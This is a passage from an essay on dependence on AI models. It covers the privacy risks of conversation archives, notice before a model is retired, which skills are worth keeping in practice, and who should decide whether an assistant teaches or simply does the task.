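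Keeping a copy is a privacy risk. Two years of conversations may include someone's illnesses, debts and family arguments, all in one file on a laptop. Someone who mainly needs a few dates and promises may be better off writing those down and not saving the rest.

People may never open these files. A monthly list of new facts might work better than a complete archive, especially if the assistant began with facts that the user had mentioned only once and that appeared in no connected email or calendar. Those facts, such as the landlord's promise, are the most likely to exist nowhere else.

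A backup that people trust could also make them remember less, since people tend to forget what they expect a computer to keep. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the backup works and they know how to use it. The worst arrangement would be a backup that people trust but have never tried to restore from.

### Warning before the assistant goes

Like the older wives in Hsu's study, people have more reason to prepare for a loss when they expect it. Notice of an assistant's retirement gives them a date by which to relearn what they need and copy what they want to keep.

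Companies vary widely in how much notice they give. Developers who build products on Anthropic's models get at least 60 days before the company retires one. Ordinary ChatGPT users got about two weeks before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although the company had said the previous August that it would give plenty of notice. Owners of Humane's AI Pin got ten days' notice.

Two weeks' notice is probably too short for someone to relearn how to run a payroll, though it is long enough to download a file. A sensible notice period would depend on how long the slowest important job takes to hand over. A household might need a weekend to copy its records and choose a new product, while a company that has built its own tools around a model might need several months.

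It would also help to let people use the old and new assistants side by side for a while. They could give both the same task to see what the new one gets wrong, and find out which of their own habits depended on the old one. Before the old assistant goes, teams should write down who checks what, since newcomers fit in more easily when they can see how a group works.

Long transitions are expensive for companies because they must keep computers running for a shrinking number of users. Sometimes they are impossible, as when a government orders a ban. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it has released for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring one back. But a preserved model doesn't help former users if they can't use it. Most of them would benefit more from being able to download their data for some months after the service stops. Offering downloads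 costs far less than running the model, and it would also help people whose accounts closed without warning.

An assistant could also remind people of skills they haven't used. It might tell the payroll manager that nobody has calculated overtime without it since March. *Introducing study mode* mentions a related idea that OpenAI is exploring for students, goal setting and progress tracking across conversations. We don't know whether such reminders would lead anyone to practise. They could also be wrong, because the assistant can't see what people do without it. The manager may have been calculating overtime on paper every week. Asking "When did you last do this yourself?" would be more accurate and require less monitoring.

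### Which skills are worth keeping

Nobody can stay in practice at everything they hand to an assistant, and trying would defeat the purpose of using one. The skills most worth keeping are those that people are fairly likely to need on their own and whose loss would cause serious problems.

Heydari gives a rule for choosing between ways of working with AI that can make this more precise. A new arrangement is worth adopting if

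Δ + γL > κ

Δ is how much better or worse the new arrangement performs now, and L is how much more the abilities it leaves people with will be worth later. The discount factor γ gives future benefits slightly less weight, and κ is the loss from switching.

Suppose, using invented figures, that practising payroll by hand takes $400 of staff time every quarter, so Δ is −$400. There is a 2% chance that the assistant will be unavailable on pay day next quarter, in which case late wages will cost the company $30,000 unless the team has practised. Practising is therefore worth 2% of $30,000, or $600, which is $594 today with a γ of 0.99. The company gains $194, so practising is worthwhile if it costs less than that to set up. If the chance of an outage were only 1%, the company would lose about $100 by practising and should find a cheaper precaution, such as keeping last month's figures so it can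 pay each person the same amount as before until the assistant returns.

No similar calculation would justify practising rhymes for birthday cards, because a bad rhyme costs almost nothing.

People can easily underestimate how likely they are to need a skill, because they also need it to check the AI's work, even if the AI never breaks down. They may also lose an assistant when they need it most. Someone who loses their job might cancel their subscription to save money, just when they have to write job applications and ask the landlord for more time to pay rent.

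People have less reason to practise a task such as drafting a letter if another assistant can easily take over, as long as the two assistants don't fail together. Practice makes most sense for skills that take months to learn and that the person would need within hours of losing the assistant, such as recognising a dangerous drug interaction on a hospital ward.

### Who should decide

Many people want a task done without a lesson. A parent who asks for a letter to the school at eleven at night doesn't want guiding questions. Liu and colleagues argue that AI should support people's long-term competence and should sometimes decline to help, as a good mentor does. But a mentor's student has usually agreed to be taught. An assistant that withheld an answer without that agreement would be making a judgment about how its user should spend their time.

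This matters most for people who rely on AI because of a disability or their age. Someone with severe dyslexia may be unable to write to the council without an assistant. Making them try first would restore a barrier the assistant had removed. They need a substitute, such as a second assistant or a person who can help. A man with failing memory may be unable to relearn his medicines, but his daughter can keep a printed list.

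However, people don't always choose in the moment what they would choose on reflection. In a survey of 1,032 Chinese university students by the newspaper China Youth Daily (2026), 49% said they habitually turned to AI instead of working problems out, and 44% felt that core abilities such as writing and solving problems were declining. Only 25% said they used AI just for ideas and did all the main work themselves. In a company survey that Gomes (2026) describes in *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"*, learning was the top reason people gave for using AI, but people who want to learn can still ask for the answer when an assignment is due the next morning.

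AI companies are not well placed to settle this for everyone. They earn more when people keep using their products, so they have little reason to tell a customer that she could now manage without them. They could also push teaching on people who don't want it. OpenAI has said that it plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knows what works. That would help students who never find the setting, but it could annoy people who only want a letter written.

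It seems fairer to leave the decision about practice to the person who would be harmed by a failure. Whether a man's own letters get worse is mainly his business, but passengers may die if a pilot can't fly by hand, so regulators set minimum standards instead of letting pilots choose how much to practice. Employers can reasonably require practice in payroll, and schools in algebra, because workers depend on their wages and students have enrolled to learn.

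For everyone else, the assistant could do the task by default and let users name the few skills they want to keep. A student might choose in September to get hints in mathematics and finished work, such as translations, in everything else. She could also ask for a day's delay before any change takes effect, so that she can't switch to finished answers on a Sunday evening to get her mathematics homework done.
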